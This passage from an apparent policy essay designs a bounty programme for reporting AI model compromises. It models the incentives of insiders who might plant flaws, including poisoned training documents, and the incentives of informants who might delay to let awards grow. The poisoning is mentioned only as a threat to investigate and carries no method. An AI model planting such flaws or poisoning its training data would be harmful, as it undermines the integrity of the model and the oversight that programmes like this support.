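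### Planted flaws

A well-paid insider would be foolish to plant a flaw and have a friend report it for a small bounty, but a $3 million award might tempt them. Suppose investigators catch 30 per cent of such schemes before paying. The pair can then expect $2.1 million from the award on average, so getting caught would have to cost them more than $7 million to make the scheme unprofitable. If investigators catch 60 per cent, a cost of just over $2 million is enough. Investigating where a flaw came from before paying for it is therefore a good use of the programme's money.

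The rules should exclude from payment anyone who caused the flaw on purpose, and anyone working with them. Investigators can usually see who wrote a line of code, but tracing a poisoned document in the training data may take months, which would delay payment to honest informants too. Paying part of the reward early would make the wait easier, and the authority should pay the rest if investigators have not traced the flaw's origin within a fixed period.

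The rule could also frighten engineers who made an honest mistake. Someone who realises that they left a server open should report it that day. They need a written promise that the company won't punish them for an accident they report promptly, but they don't need an award. The separate leniency terms cover accomplices who confess.

### Waiting for a larger reward

Cutting an award by 10 per cent for each week of delay, as proposed earlier, doesn't always stop an informant from waiting for the award to grow. If a $3 million award grows by $500,000 a week as the damage spreads, an informant who waits two weeks gets 80 per cent of $4 million, or $3.2 million, instead of $3 million. To remove this incentive, the authority should calculate the award from the damage at the time the informant first had good reason to suspect a compromise, and then apply the cut.

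Such a rule is hard on people who delay out of fear. The award falls to zero after ten weeks, so an employee who has hesitated for three months has no financial reason to report. The authority could stop reducing the award once it reaches 30 per cent of the original amount. Informants would still lose money by waiting, but they would always receive some payment for a late report.

A falling award also encourages people to report before they have much evidence, which gives the staff who check reports more work. The authority could let an informant set the reporting date with a short notice and then allow 30 days to add details, provided that the notice says enough for investigators to start protecting the model. Investigators would still have to establish when the informant first became suspicious. Informants will be tempted to give a later date, but messages to colleagues and records of who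 opened a file will sometimes show that they were suspicious earlier.
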